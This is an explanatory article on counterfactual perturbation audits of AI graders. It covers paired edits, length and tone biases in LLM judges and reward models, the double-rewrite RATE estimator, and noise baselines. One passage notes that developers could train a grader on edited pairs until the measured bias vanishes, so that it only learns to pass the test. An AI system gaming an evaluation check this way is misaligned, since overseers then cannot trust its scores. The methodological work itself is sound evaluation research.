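# Counterfactual Perturbation Audits of AI Graders

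## What is a counterfactual perturbation audit?

A counterfactual perturbation audit is an experiment on an AI system that grades answers. The auditor edits an answer to change one feature, such as its length or the confidence of its tone, and has the system grade both versions. The edit is called the perturbation, and the edited version is called the counterfactual because it shows what the answer would have been with only that feature changed. The average difference between the two grades over many such pairs measures how much the feature affects the grade.

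There are two kinds of graders. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the sort of system behind a chatbot, prompted to rate an answer or choose between answers, often using a written list of criteria called a rubric. A reward model gives an answer a numerical score, and its developers train it on preference data, which records which answers people preferred. Either kind can work in two formats. In single-answer scoring, the grader receives one answer and returns a mark or a pass or fail. In pairwise choice, it receives two answers to the same question and picks one.

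The main attraction of AI graders is that they are cheaper and faster than human graders, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes. Researchers use LLM judges to score models on benchmarks, and developers use the verdicts as rewards in training, according to *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Reward models have similar uses. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes how they are used to train language models after the initial stage, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and for evaluation. A fault in a grader can therefore spread to models trained on its scores. If the grader favours padded answers, for example, those models may learn to pad.

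### Why agreement with people is not enough

AI graders are usually judged by how well they agree with human raters, and by that measure they can look very good. In an early, much-cited result, strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges that passed its test of human-likeness scored between 0.781 and 0.816, about the same as the average of 0.801 for pairs of human raters.

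But agreement compares only verdicts, and different rules can produce the same verdicts on a given set of answers. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports Google's warning that overall agreement is misleading when most of the test items are sound. If 90 of 100 answers are sound, a judge that passes everything will agree with a careful human on 90 of them and catch no errors. Kappa detects this particular problem, because it gives such a judge a score of 0.

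Kappa does not show whether a grader is judging quality or following something correlated with it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built predictors that could read only the surface of an answer, such as its length, punctuation and formatting. On MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot conversations with human votes on the better of two answers, these predictors matched 67.4% of the votes (a kappa of 0.348), where guessing would match 50%. A grader could therefore achieve a fair part of the possible agreement while ignoring what the answers say. The human voters may themselves have been voting partly for length, and Chen and colleagues could not determine whether they were.

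Two graders can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, compared LLM judges with clinicians on whether a chatbot's medical answer left out something important. When both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. The result shows how little we can infer about a judge's reasons from a matching verdict. It doesn't prove that a judge with high agreement has the wrong reasons, because these judges were at or slightly above chance in telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

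With reward models, the difficulty starts in training. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) explains that limited preference data cannot separate the true standard from wrong ones that fit the same examples. If the better answers in the data were usually longer, "prefer the better answer" and "prefer the longer answer" will both fit fairly well. The two standards begin to favor different answers later, when a model under training starts to produce whatever scores highest. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), a robotics study, likewise explains that a reward model can be accurate on held-back examples and still train a worse system, because it relies on features that correlate with the right label without causing it.

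### The paired design

The audit tests whether a specific change affects the grade, rather than whether the grader agrees with people. In an example from Ye and colleagues, two assistants answer a question about multiplying vectors. Both reach the correct result, 11, but Assistant A explains it better. After a judge compares the answers, the auditor has another language model either lengthen Assistant B's answer without adding substance or attach an invented textbook citation to it. The same judge then compares the answers again. B's answer is no better than before, so a judge that chose A the first time should choose A again.

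The auditor keeps everything else fixed, including the question, the rubric, the grader and its settings, then repeats the procedure over many answers and averages the differences. Since a language model may grade the same text differently on two occasions, a careful auditor also has the unedited answers graded several times to measure how much the verdict varies when nothing has changed. In *MAWILE*, Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) do this with their audit tool of the same name.

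The quantity that the audit estimates is the average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of medical and social experiments:

ATE = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

Here x is the question or prompt, and y is the answer. Version y(1) of the answer has the target feature, the one property under test, and y(0) is the same answer without it. R(x, y) is the grader's score for answer y to question x. Subtracting the score of y(0) from the score of y(1) gives the feature's effect on one answer, and E, the expected value, is the average of that effect over all the questions and answers the auditor cares about. In practice, the auditor estimates this average from a sample. If three long versions score 7, 5 and 8 and their short counterparts score 6, 5 and 6, the differences are 1, 0 and 2, so the estimated effect of length is 1 point.

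The formula also applies to pairwise choice. Let R be 1 when the grader picks the answer and 0 when it picks the rival, which stays unchanged. The average treatment effect is then the change in the share of comparisons in which the grader picks the answer.

Reber and colleagues point out what makes such an effect hard to observe: for any answer, the world normally supplies only one of the two versions. In medicine this is a permanent obstacle, because a patient who has taken the drug cannot also be the same patient who has not. An auditor of graders is better placed. The same grader can read both versions, and the only thing missing is the second text, which someone can write. (Writing it so that nothing else changes is harder than it sounds.)

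The average depends on which answers it includes. Lengthening short answers may raise their scores a good deal, while shortening long answers may lower theirs only slightly. Reber and colleagues therefore distinguished the effect among answers that have the feature from the effect among those that lack it, and found that the two can differ substantially. The average can also be near zero when a grader rewards length on some questions and penalises it on others.

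### Why existing grades mislead

Long answers differ from short ones in more than length. Comparing the mean scores of long and short answers in an existing archive would therefore not isolate the effect of length, although such archives are plentiful and the comparison would be much easier than an audit.

Suppose a grader ignores length and gives every correct answer 8 and every wrong answer 4. In the archive, 80% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones are correct. The long answers therefore average 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, and the short ones average 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6. The 1.6-point gap comes entirely from the difference in correctness, not from length. A paired test would show no gap, because this grader still gives a short correct answer 8 after it is lengthened without changing its content.

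The comparison can also hide a real bias. Suppose a second grader works the same way but adds a full point for length, and 40% of the long answers in the archive are correct, compared with 65% of the short ones. Both groups then average 6.6.

A larger archive would fix neither problem, because it would only make the estimate of the gap more precise, not more accurate. In these toy cases, an analyst could fix both by comparing long and short answers only among the correct ones. But real answers also differ in tone, layout, spelling and many other ways, and the analyst can control only for differences that someone has recorded.

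Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a feature that should not affect a film review's score, namely whether the review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors to the reviews that did, left the others unchanged, and had a reward model score them all. A comparison of average scores showed a penalty for opening with a vowel, and the penalty grew as they added more errors. Their own estimate, based on rewritten reviews, stayed near zero throughout. On leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects of length than the rewriting method did. Developers had built one of these models to correct length bias and other faults in an earlier model, and the rewriting method showed less improvement than the simple comparison did.

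In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) move from correlation to intervention. They first trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the rubric text alone. It beat chance, but this may only reflect that some criteria are harder to meet and that their wording shows it. So they kept the conversation and the rubric fixed and gave the judge two answers, one written to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The verdict reversed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The judge was a small, old model, Qwen2.5-7B, and another small model wrote the answers, so some of the pairs may not have differed as intended. Even so, differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain this result, because both answers in a pair respond to the same question.

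### Invariance pairs and sensitivity pairs

An audit needs two kinds of pairs. In an invariance pair, such as those made with the padded answer and the fake citation, both inputs deserve the same verdict, so a consistent difference counts against the grader. Bagaria and colleagues used sensitivity pairs, in which the inputs deserve different verdicts and the lack of a difference counts against the grader.

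The same edit can belong to either type, depending on what the grader is supposed to assess. Chen and colleagues give the example of a change in register, such as from formal to casual. This edit should change the verdict if the criterion is tone, but not if the criterion is whether a claim fits its evidence. In one audit with MAWILE, the software that proposed the tests left changes of length out of the invariance set, because depth was part of the rubric and a longer answer might have deserved a higher mark.

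Either type of test is easy to pass on its own. A grader that gave every answer a 7 would pass every invariance test, much like Chen and colleagues' example of a thermometer that is perfectly stable because it is stuck at one reading. A grader that changed its verdict after any edit would pass every sensitivity test.

Chen and colleagues found evidence of this danger in practice. They asked seven judges, including light models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the format, register or order of a sentence. Others made the claim bolder, for instance by extending it to a wider population or deleting a "may", and human annotators decided which edits had that effect. The judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the first group and changed them on only 31.9% of the second. The second figure is the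 worrying one. The first is partly a result of the method, which set each judge's cut-off so that its verdict would stay the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

Hassell and colleagues found a similar pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, judged about 90% of the solutions correctly, and harmless edits changed its verdict less than 4% of the time. But when they deliberately damaged a solution, the model lowered its verdict, as it should, in at most 10% of cases. High accuracy and stability together therefore did not guarantee sensitivity to damage. Stability did not guarantee accuracy either, since on MT-Bench the same model was the steadiest of three judges under harmless edits but the least accurate.

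### From job applications to language software

The design is older than language models. Economists who study hiring have long faced a version of the archive problem. Employers see things about applicants that survey data do not record, so a gap in outcomes between two groups may have many causes. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided this problem in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) by inventing the applicants. They built on earlier, mostly British experiments and answered over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, randomly assigning each a distinctively White or African-American name. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names.

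Each employer usually received four different résumés, two with each kind of name, and random assignment evened out the differences between the résumés over the whole experiment. Two copies of one résumé under different names would have looked odd to an employer. A grader that assesses each version in a separate session can't compare them, so the auditor can match the texts far more closely.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought paired tests to language software with a toolkit called CheckList. The tests borrow from metamorphic testing, a technique for checking programs when nobody knows the correct output. The tester may still know how a change in the input should affect the output. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet to an airline should not alter the sentiment a program assigns, and adding "You are lame." should not make the sentiment more positive. Google's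 commercial sentiment tool failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases, although standard benchmarks had suggested that models were as accurate as humans at such tasks. Audits of AI graders use both kinds of test. The auditor does not need to know the correct grade for any answer, only to judge soundly whether two answers deserve the same one.

Trust in an audit's result depends first on construct validity, the degree to which the test measures what its users think it measures. Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the names on résumés to change perceived race, but a name may also suggest social class, so they used birth records on mothers' education to argue that class did not explain the gap. Similarly, an edit meant to add length may also add a fact. Statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, matters too. Earlier hiring studies sent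 pairs of actors to interviews, but actors were so expensive that the studies used few of them, and one badly matched pair might drive the findings. Edited answers cost far less, though detecting a small effect can still require a great many. A third problem is that developers can train a grader on edited pairs until the measured effect disappears. The grader may then have become better at judging answers, or it may only have learned to pass the test. The résumé experiment did not really face this problem, because no employer had practised on the résumés beforehand.

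## How are the pairs made, and can an imperfect rewrite isolate one feature?

An auditor can make a pair by editing an answer with a fixed rule, having a language model rewrite it, or leaving it alone and changing a label or note that the grader reads beside it. Rules are easy to check but can make only crude edits. Language models can change almost any feature, including tone and confidence, but they usually change other things as well, which is the main difficulty in making pairs. Auditors can try to find and discard the bad pairs or to make the errors cancel.

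### Fixed rules

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) builds every pair by rule. It takes a good reference answer and damages it in one of five ways: cutting off the last sentences, reordering the sentences, altering the numbers, deleting names, or repeating some sentences at the end. The original should always win, so nobody has to grade the answers first. Repetition tests whether the judge favors length, because the longer answer is the worse one. The judge sees each pair in both orders, since some judges favor whichever answer comes first.

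KC tried this on a small Qwen model in four languages. With ten reference answers per language, two levels of severity and two orders, the judge made 40 decisions about padded answers in each language. It preferred the padded answer 3 times in English and 10 times in Hindi. With only ten reference answers per language, that difference could easily come from the particular answers. The test was also mild, because by KC's formula both levels of severity add just one repeated sentence.

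KC says the correct verdict is known "by construction", which is a little too strong because its rules ignore what an answer says. Cutting the end off a rambling answer may improve it, and a rule that alters numbers leaves an answer without numbers unchanged. A rule that finds names by their capital letters will find none in Hindi or Arabic, whose scripts have no capitals. KC uses blunt rules to make sure they damage the answers, and accepts that they do not cover subtler faults such as a slightly wrong fact.

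Rules also work well for changing layout. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing tool from the research institute RAND. Some of its tests add or remove blank lines, insert extra spaces or indent lines. Because these edits don't change the words, they preserve the facts.

The results on student essays are weak evidence about layout, although Dev and colleagues conclude that it disturbs judges more than paraphrasing does. Four judges marked the essays from 1 to 6, and on average their marks matched the expected ones for between 35% and 52.5% of the essays with altered layout. But they matched for only 37.5% of exact copies, and the harness counts these matches instead of comparing the marks given to two versions of an essay. The gap was clearer on answers to harmful requests, where the match rate was 68% for copies and 50% to 62% for altered layouts,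 though the samples were very small.

### Rewrites by a language model

CALM, the testing framework of Ye and colleagues, uses GPT-4-Turbo for edits that no simple rule can make, such as making an answer sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful for the test of emotional tone. For the length test, the model is prompted to expand an answer without going beyond its scope.

Ye and colleagues started from pairs in which one answer was better, and they lengthened the worse one. This edit can change the verdict of a judge that favors longer answers, but not of one that penalizes them, because the worse answer still loses. The choice of which answer to edit can decide the result of an audit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its original verdict 25.9% of the time when they made the better answer sad, and 97% of the time when they made the worse answer sad. An auditor who edited only the worse answers would have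 concluded that sadness hardly affected this judge's verdicts.

In one of their examples, a rewrite meant to make an answer angry also made it condescending. The question was whether a word would appear between two guide words in a dictionary, and the angry version of the answer included "not rocket science" and "Get it right!" The judge switched to the rival answer and mentioned the confrontational tone, but a single pair cannot show whether the anger or the condescension changed the verdict.

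Longer material takes more elaborate editing. Dev and colleagues also altered transcripts that record an AI agent's actions over many steps. One model planned the edits, another carried them out message by message, and a third kept a running summary so that later edits would fit the earlier ones. Human reviewers accepted the edited essays and short answers without changes, but they had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts in which the software had tried to introduce a violation and 2 of the 16 it had tried to improve. Dev and colleagues mainly blame the safeguards of GPT-4o, the editing model.

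### A note beside an untouched answer

Other CALM tests leave the answers unchanged, which is the surest way to keep their facts intact, and add a sentence to the judge's instructions. The sentence may be a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer, or that the author of an answer is a refugee. In one test, it is only an irrelevant detail, such as that Assistant A loves eating pasta.

The pasta test is useful because adding any sentence may change some verdicts. GPT-4o kept its verdict 79.1% of the time after a note about popularity and 79.0% of the time after an irrelevant one, which gives no sign that popularity itself mattered. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 61.0% and 87.8%, which suggests that popularity did matter. The comparison is rough because Ye and colleagues used 150 questions for one test and 439 for the other. The next section covers these baselines, including paraphrases.

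### Checking the pairs

For an invariance pair, the edit must change the target feature, preserve the facts, and leave everything else that could affect the grade unchanged. If the edit makes the answer worse, a lower score may be correct. Researchers have often not verified these conditions. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of AI judges for edited images, reviews earlier audits and finds that some researchers assumed their edits were harmless, some checked a small sample by hand, and some left rewritten versions unchecked. One study avoided the problem by collecting human ratings of both versions.

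Software can do part of the checking. The editing pipeline in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) has a second model review each rewrite and then applies five automatic tests. For rewrites that change the gender markers in a text, the pipeline requires, among other things, that the text has changed, that its gender markers match the request, and that its word count is between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original. The researchers discard any rewrite that fails. The tests have to suit the target feature, since a word-count limit that helps prevent padding in an audit of gender would restrict the feature that an audit of length needs to vary.

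The same pipeline lets the editing model declare an edit infeasible, which is useful because some texts lack the feature. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, its rewrite described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". GPT-4o also often answered questions instead of rewriting them. The researchers found such problems by reading the output and then revised their instructions.

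Facts are harder to check than word counts. In *VoirDire*, a method for combining the scores of several judges, Shin and Sala (2026) have a model remove redundancy while preserving claims, sentiment and numbers, and keep only the pairs that pass automatic checks. A program can easily confirm that every number is still there, but it will have more trouble detecting whether a claim has become broader. Chen and colleagues point out that the size of the edit is also an unreliable guide, because changing two words can alter the correct verdict, while completely rewriting a paragraph may not.

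Chen and colleagues had people decide which edits changed the correct verdict, and required agreement of at least 0.75. They also used models from three separate families to write, verify and judge the edits, because one model doing all three jobs could miss the same error each time. But Shin and Sala used the model that wrote their edits as one of the judges.

Ye and colleagues had five people review their rewrites. The reviewers found the intended change in every lengthened answer and no unintended bias in 92.8% of them. GPT-4o changed its verdict on only 2.3% of the pairs in the length test, so the other 7.2% of rewrites could in principle account for every change. Under the guidelines, reviewers also checked for other biases, but they might not have flagged a new fact that looked harmless.

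### A large effect that did not exist

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes what can happen when nobody reads the pairs. The experiment tested whether three judges could tell a faithful answer about a Turkish text from a false one. A language model, DeepSeek, wrote both answers in these sensitivity pairs. One judge, GLM, had a selection accuracy of about 64%, compared with 96% on English pairs from an existing benchmark.

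The 32-point gap persisted in every test Ballı tried. It had appeared with 50 pairs and was still there with 500. A plausible explanation was that GLM's developers had trained earlier versions mostly on Chinese and English. In a controlled experiment, GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100% when Gemini wrote the answers instead of DeepSeek, and Ballı concluded that GLM had particular trouble with DeepSeek's false answers.

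Ballı then read a sample of the pairs and found no proper false answers. In 81% of cases, the text given as the false answer was the start of a conversational opening, such as the Turkish for "of course", cut off after a few words. Another 12.2% were copies of the true answer, and the rest were fragments.

The fault came from a limit of five tokens (words or pieces of words) on the judges' replies. That is enough for "A" or "B", but the program applied the same limit to DeepSeek when it wrote the answers. Gemini's answers went through separate code without the limit. Ballı raised the limit to 300 tokens and told DeepSeek to leave out the openings, after which 98.8% of the false answers were sound. GLM's accuracy on them was 100%.

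More data and better experiments did not help because they covered only the judges' verdicts, not the texts. Ballı had found a strong clue, which was that DeepSeek's false answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. But this seemed to fit the theory, since very short answers might be hardest for the judge with the weakest Turkish.

The same fault could distort a real preference. Ballı showed the judges an answer with and without a bullet mark in front of it. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 43% of the time when the Turkish answers had one or two words, and 81% of the time when they had at least 16. An audit with truncated answers would therefore have got the direction of its preference wrong. (Ballı always showed the two versions in the same order, so a preference for one position may have affected both figures.)

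In software testing, an oracle is a procedure for deciding whether a program's output is correct. Ballı argues that edits made by rule have an oracle, because a program can compare the edited text with the original. As a demonstration, Ballı wrote a rule to change the first number in each of 50 sentences and made it silently skip 20 of them. A simple comparison of the texts found all 20, with no false alarms. Answers that a model writes freely have no complete check of this kind. Still, in the failed experiment, the comparison would have caught the 12.2% of false answers that were copies, and a word count should have raised suspicion about the rest.

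Ballı's advice is to read 15 to 20 items from each condition before computing any statistics. If a share p of the items is faulty, the number n needed to see at least one faulty item with probability C is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty item, a reader needs to check 13 items if 30% are faulty, 44 if 10% are faulty, and 62 at the 7.2% rate that Ye and colleagues found in their lengthened answers. The formula also assumes that the reader recognizes every fault, which is much easier with a truncated answer than with a subtly altered claim.

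### Why a single rewrite is biased

Reading and filtering will not solve the problem if the rewriting model makes the same unwanted change to nearly every text. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost always corrects typing errors, whatever they ask it to change. In another test, they had it reverse the sentiment of a set of answers, then reverse it back. The scores should have returned to their original values if only the sentiment had changed, but they did not.

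To see how this affects an audit, let Re(y, w) be the rewritten version of answer y, where w is 1 if the rewrite should have the target feature and 0 if it should lack it. Suppose the original has the feature. The auditor would like to compare it with y(0), a version that differs in nothing else, but has only the rewrite Re(y, 0). The error in the rewrite's score is

ε = R(x, Re(y, 0)) − R(x, y(0))

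The estimate from a single rewrite is then

R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) = [R(x, y) − R(x, y(0))] − ε

The part in square brackets is the true effect. Correcting typos nearly always pushes the score in the same direction, so a larger sample does not remove the error this introduces, as it would if the error were random and averaged zero.

Reber and colleagues' solution is to have the model rewrite its own rewrite. Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), compares the scores of the two rewrites and never uses the original's score, so the model has rewritten both texts being compared.

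The procedure has four steps:

1. Label each original answer as having the feature (w = 1) or lacking it (w = 0).
2. Have a language model rewrite the answer to the opposite state, changing nothing else.
3. Have it rewrite the result back to the original state.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it.

For an answer that started with the feature, the difference is

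R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

For an answer that started without it, the difference is

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average within each group estimates the effect on answers of that kind. The average treatment effect is the mean of these two averages, weighted by group size. The second rewrite adds little cost, since Reber and colleagues rewrote 25,000 film reviews twice for about $60.

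### The typing-error example

In the vowel experiment from the previous section, the target feature was whether a film review begins with a vowel, and only the reviews that did so contained added typing errors. One of them went through these three versions:

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It wsa great to see smoe of | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
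| Rewrite | Great to see some of | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | It was great to see some of | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original review with a single rewrite gives an apparent effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for beginning with a vowel. The reward model scored the original lower because of its typing errors, which GPT-4o had removed without being asked. RATE compares the two versions without typing errors and gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

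This works even when the rewrites are not faithful. In another review, GPT-4o replaced "My girlfriend" with "An ex-girlfriend" to get an opening vowel, which added a breakup to the story. The second rewrite used "My ex-girlfriend". Because both rewrites included the breakup, it could not affect the difference between them, which was only −0.1.

### What the theorem proves

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer under two main assumptions. The first is that off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o must be just as likely to fix typos when it adds an opening vowel as when it removes one. The changes may be random, as long as they come from the same distribution in both directions.

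The second assumption is that the reward is a sum of two separate parts:

R = A(target feature and everything that rewriting leaves alone) + B(everything that rewriting may disturb)

The target feature must not interact with the answer's other features, so a typing error must lower the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the target feature.

The proof is short. Write A(1) for the first part when the feature is present and A(0) when it is absent, and let ξ₁ and ξ₂ stand for the disturbed properties of the texts with and without the feature. The expected difference between the two rewrites is

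A(1) − A(0) + E[B(ξ₁)] − E[B(ξ₂)]

The first assumption means that the two B terms have the same expected value, so they cancel. The second means that A(1) − A(0) is also the effect the feature would have had in the original text, with its typing errors. RATE is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples. Its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so using four times as many answers roughly halves it. The theorem also requires bounded rewards, independently sampled answers, and a population that includes answers with and without the feature.

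The theorem does not show that a real rewriting model or reward model meets its assumptions. Reber and colleagues acknowledge this and say the purpose is to show that the method can work at all. RATE's measurement also depends on the auditor's instruction, because "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" are different edits.

The second assumption can fail. Suppose formal language adds 2 points to the score of a clean answer but only 1 point to that of an answer full of typos, and all the originals are full of typos. Since the model corrects the typos in both rewrites, RATE will estimate the effect at 2 points, which is correct for clean answers but not for the originals.

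Errors may also accumulate. The first assumption implies that a second rewrite leaves the text no more polished, on average, than the first. Suppose instead that each rewrite adds polish worth half a point. For answers that started with the feature, the version with the feature has been rewritten twice and the version without it once, so the estimate is half a point too high. The reverse holds for answers that started without the feature, so their estimate is half a point too low. If the groups are the same size, the overall average will still be right, but the two group estimates will be a full point apart even when the feature affects both groups equally. Reber and colleagues found differences between such groups, and this error could explain part of them.

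### Experiments with a known or nearly known answer

In the vowel experiment, the true effect is almost certainly near zero. As Reber and colleagues added typing errors, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of average scores both became more and more negative.

A second experiment replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model that classifies text as positive or negative. Length should have little effect on its output. The researchers first selected film reviews so that length and positive sentiment were unrelated, then increased the correlation until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The simple comparison followed the correlation closely. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward while RATE held steady.

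The RATE paper also reports a test where the true effect was unknown. The test used 5,148 human-rated answers to estimate how much helpfulness raised the score from a reward model called ArmoRM, with samples selected so that the helpful answers were increasingly complex. The true effect should not depend on this selection. RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant, while the simple comparison's estimate rose. This is useful evidence that RATE is stable, though an estimate that was wrong by the same amount every time would also stay constant.

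### How much length bias was real?

Reber and colleagues found smaller effects on leading reward models with RATE than with simple comparisons, and they conclude that reported length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of the simple comparisons. Later audits have measured the preference for length in other ways.

Single rewrites can mislead here too. Reber and colleagues publish the ArmoRM scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations. Single rewrites give a positive effect of length for all eight, averaging 0.0188. With RATE's second rewrite, the effect is positive for five and negative for three, averaging 0.0020. Eight answers are far too few to measure a reward model's preference, but they show how much the second rewrite can change the estimate.

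One of the eight also suggests why RATE might understate the effect. The original was a rough list of the advantages of solid-state drives, including "Smaller form factors available". GPT-4o lengthened it, adding explanations and tidier formatting, and the score rose from 0.134 to 0.174. The second rewrite, which was meant to make it short again, scored 0.163 but still explained that the drives were smaller than hard disks and ideal for compact devices. If the second rewrite does not fully undo the first, RATE compares a long answer with a fairly long one. An auditor should therefore report the word counts of both rewrites, since a small effect may reflect a small difference in length.

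### When the errors do not cancel

Length is also a difficult case for the first assumption, because the off-target change depends on the direction of the rewrite. A model often adds facts when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one.

Suppose a reward model gives one point for each fact and nothing for length. A short answer contains three facts and scores 3. The rewriting model lengthens it and adds two facts, so the score rises to 5. It then shortens the answer and removes two facts, so the score returns to 3. RATE estimates that length is worth 2 points, although its true effect is zero. Starting with a long answer gives the same result, so averaging the two groups does not remove the error.

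In general, if the reward is additive, RATE's expected estimate is

true effect + b₁ − b₀

where b₁ is the average reward from off-target properties after a rewrite that adds the feature, and b₀ is the average after a rewrite that removes it. With corrected typing errors, b₁ and b₀ are equal. With added and removed facts, they are not, and more data will not bring them together.

The experiments above would probably not have revealed this problem. To check whether errors cancel, Reber and colleagues suggest changing the correlations in the sample and seeing whether the estimate moves. In the example, the estimate would stay at 2 points whatever the mix of answers. The DistilBERT test did involve length, but a sentiment classifier does not reward facts, so an extra fact would have barely changed its output.

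Extra facts are arguably part of what people mean by length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. An audit that lets facts and length change together measures the effect of asking for a longer answer, which may be what a developer wants to know, but it cannot show that a grader rewards padding.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two sets of pairs to try to separate length from quality. In 50 pairs, a model was told to expand an answer with more "detail and elaboration" but no new factual content. In another 25, a program cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version really was more complete. A judge that scores only on length should prefer the longer answer in both sets, while one that scores on quality should clearly prefer it only in the second. The first set is the weak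 point because it is hard to add detail without adding facts, and someone would need to check that the model had managed it.

KC's repeated sentences avoid this problem because they add words but no facts. But they make the answer repetitive, and a grader may be right to mark it down for that.

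## Is the grader responding to the feature or to any edit?

Even an edit that changes only the intended feature can mislead an auditor. Suppose the auditor changes "she" to "he" throughout an answer, without adding facts or correcting typos, and the grader changes its verdict. The grader may be responding to gender, or it may change some of its verdicts whenever any words change.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes such an edit as a compound treatment, a term from the study of cause and effect, because it combines the target feature with the wording that carries it. An auditor can't change a feature without changing the text, and can usually do so in more than one way. For example, an auditor could make an answer more confident by deleting "perhaps" or by adding "certainly". If the two edits affect the grade differently, "the effect of confidence" has no single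 value.

One remedy is to make the change in several ways and see whether the effect persists. Yang and colleagues instead measure how much a system reacts to edits that should not matter, then test whether it reacts more to the targeted edit. The weakest comparison of this kind uses two identical texts. Grading one text repeatedly is stricter, and using a paraphrase is stricter still.

### Two copies of one answer

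A judge asked to choose between an answer and an exact copy of it should call a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call any preference between duplicates "dark current", after the current that flows in a light sensor in the dark. They tested two Qwen judges on 102 answers from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for graders, using two sets of instructions. Neither judge picked a winner, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.9%. When they repeated the test on two other judges, one of them, gpt-oss-120b, picked a winner in 2 of 102 trials under one set of instructions.

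An older and smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, called a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary text. But it picked a winner in all 40 trials where both answers were empty and all 40 where they contained only spaces. Pooling the 120 trials would give a dark current of 67%, which would misrepresent how the judge handles real answers.

A judge can pass this test by calling ties too readily. Usami and colleagues also had the judges compare good answers with worse ones. When Qwen2.5-32B was told to pick a winner only if one answer had a material advantage, its success rate fell from 82% to 59%, mostly because its ties rose from 1 to 67 in 204 comparisons.

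The test also can't detect reactions to wording, because duplicates have the same wording. Qwen2.5-14B never picked a winner between ordinary duplicates, but it picked one 99% of the time when two differently worded answers met the same checklist items. In 32 of these 60 pairs it chose the same position in both orders, which is a position bias, and in 27 it chose the same answer. Those 27 choices may be reactions to wording, but nobody independently confirmed that the answers were equally good. The researchers had a firmer check for 96 pairs of differently written programs. They tested every permitted input and confirmed that both programs in each pair gave the same output. Three newer judges, told to ignore style, called every pair a tie in both orders.

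### Grading one input again

Grading the same answer repeatedly shows how often a grader's verdict changes without any edit. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. Differences between repeated scores for the same question made up 44.7% of the total variance, so a one-point gap between two versions of an answer, each scored once, may be random variation.

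Noise depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, attributes 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge, to its temperature setting of 0.7. An auditor should therefore repeat the gradings at the same settings as in the audit.

A temperature of zero does not always remove the noise. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether it broke a written safety policy. They reworded the policy without changing its meaning, measured how often the verdicts flipped, and subtracted the flip rate on identical prompts. GPT-5.4-mini flipped about 8% of its verdicts after the rewording, and Gemini 3 Flash about 9%. But on identical prompts, GPT-5.4-mini still flipped 6.8%, compared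 with 1.1% for Gemini. Rewording therefore accounted for 7.6 points of Gemini's flip rate but only 1.1 points of GPT-5.4-mini's, and those 1.1 points could be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, flipped 6.3% of its verdicts on identical prompts, and rewording added nothing to that rate.

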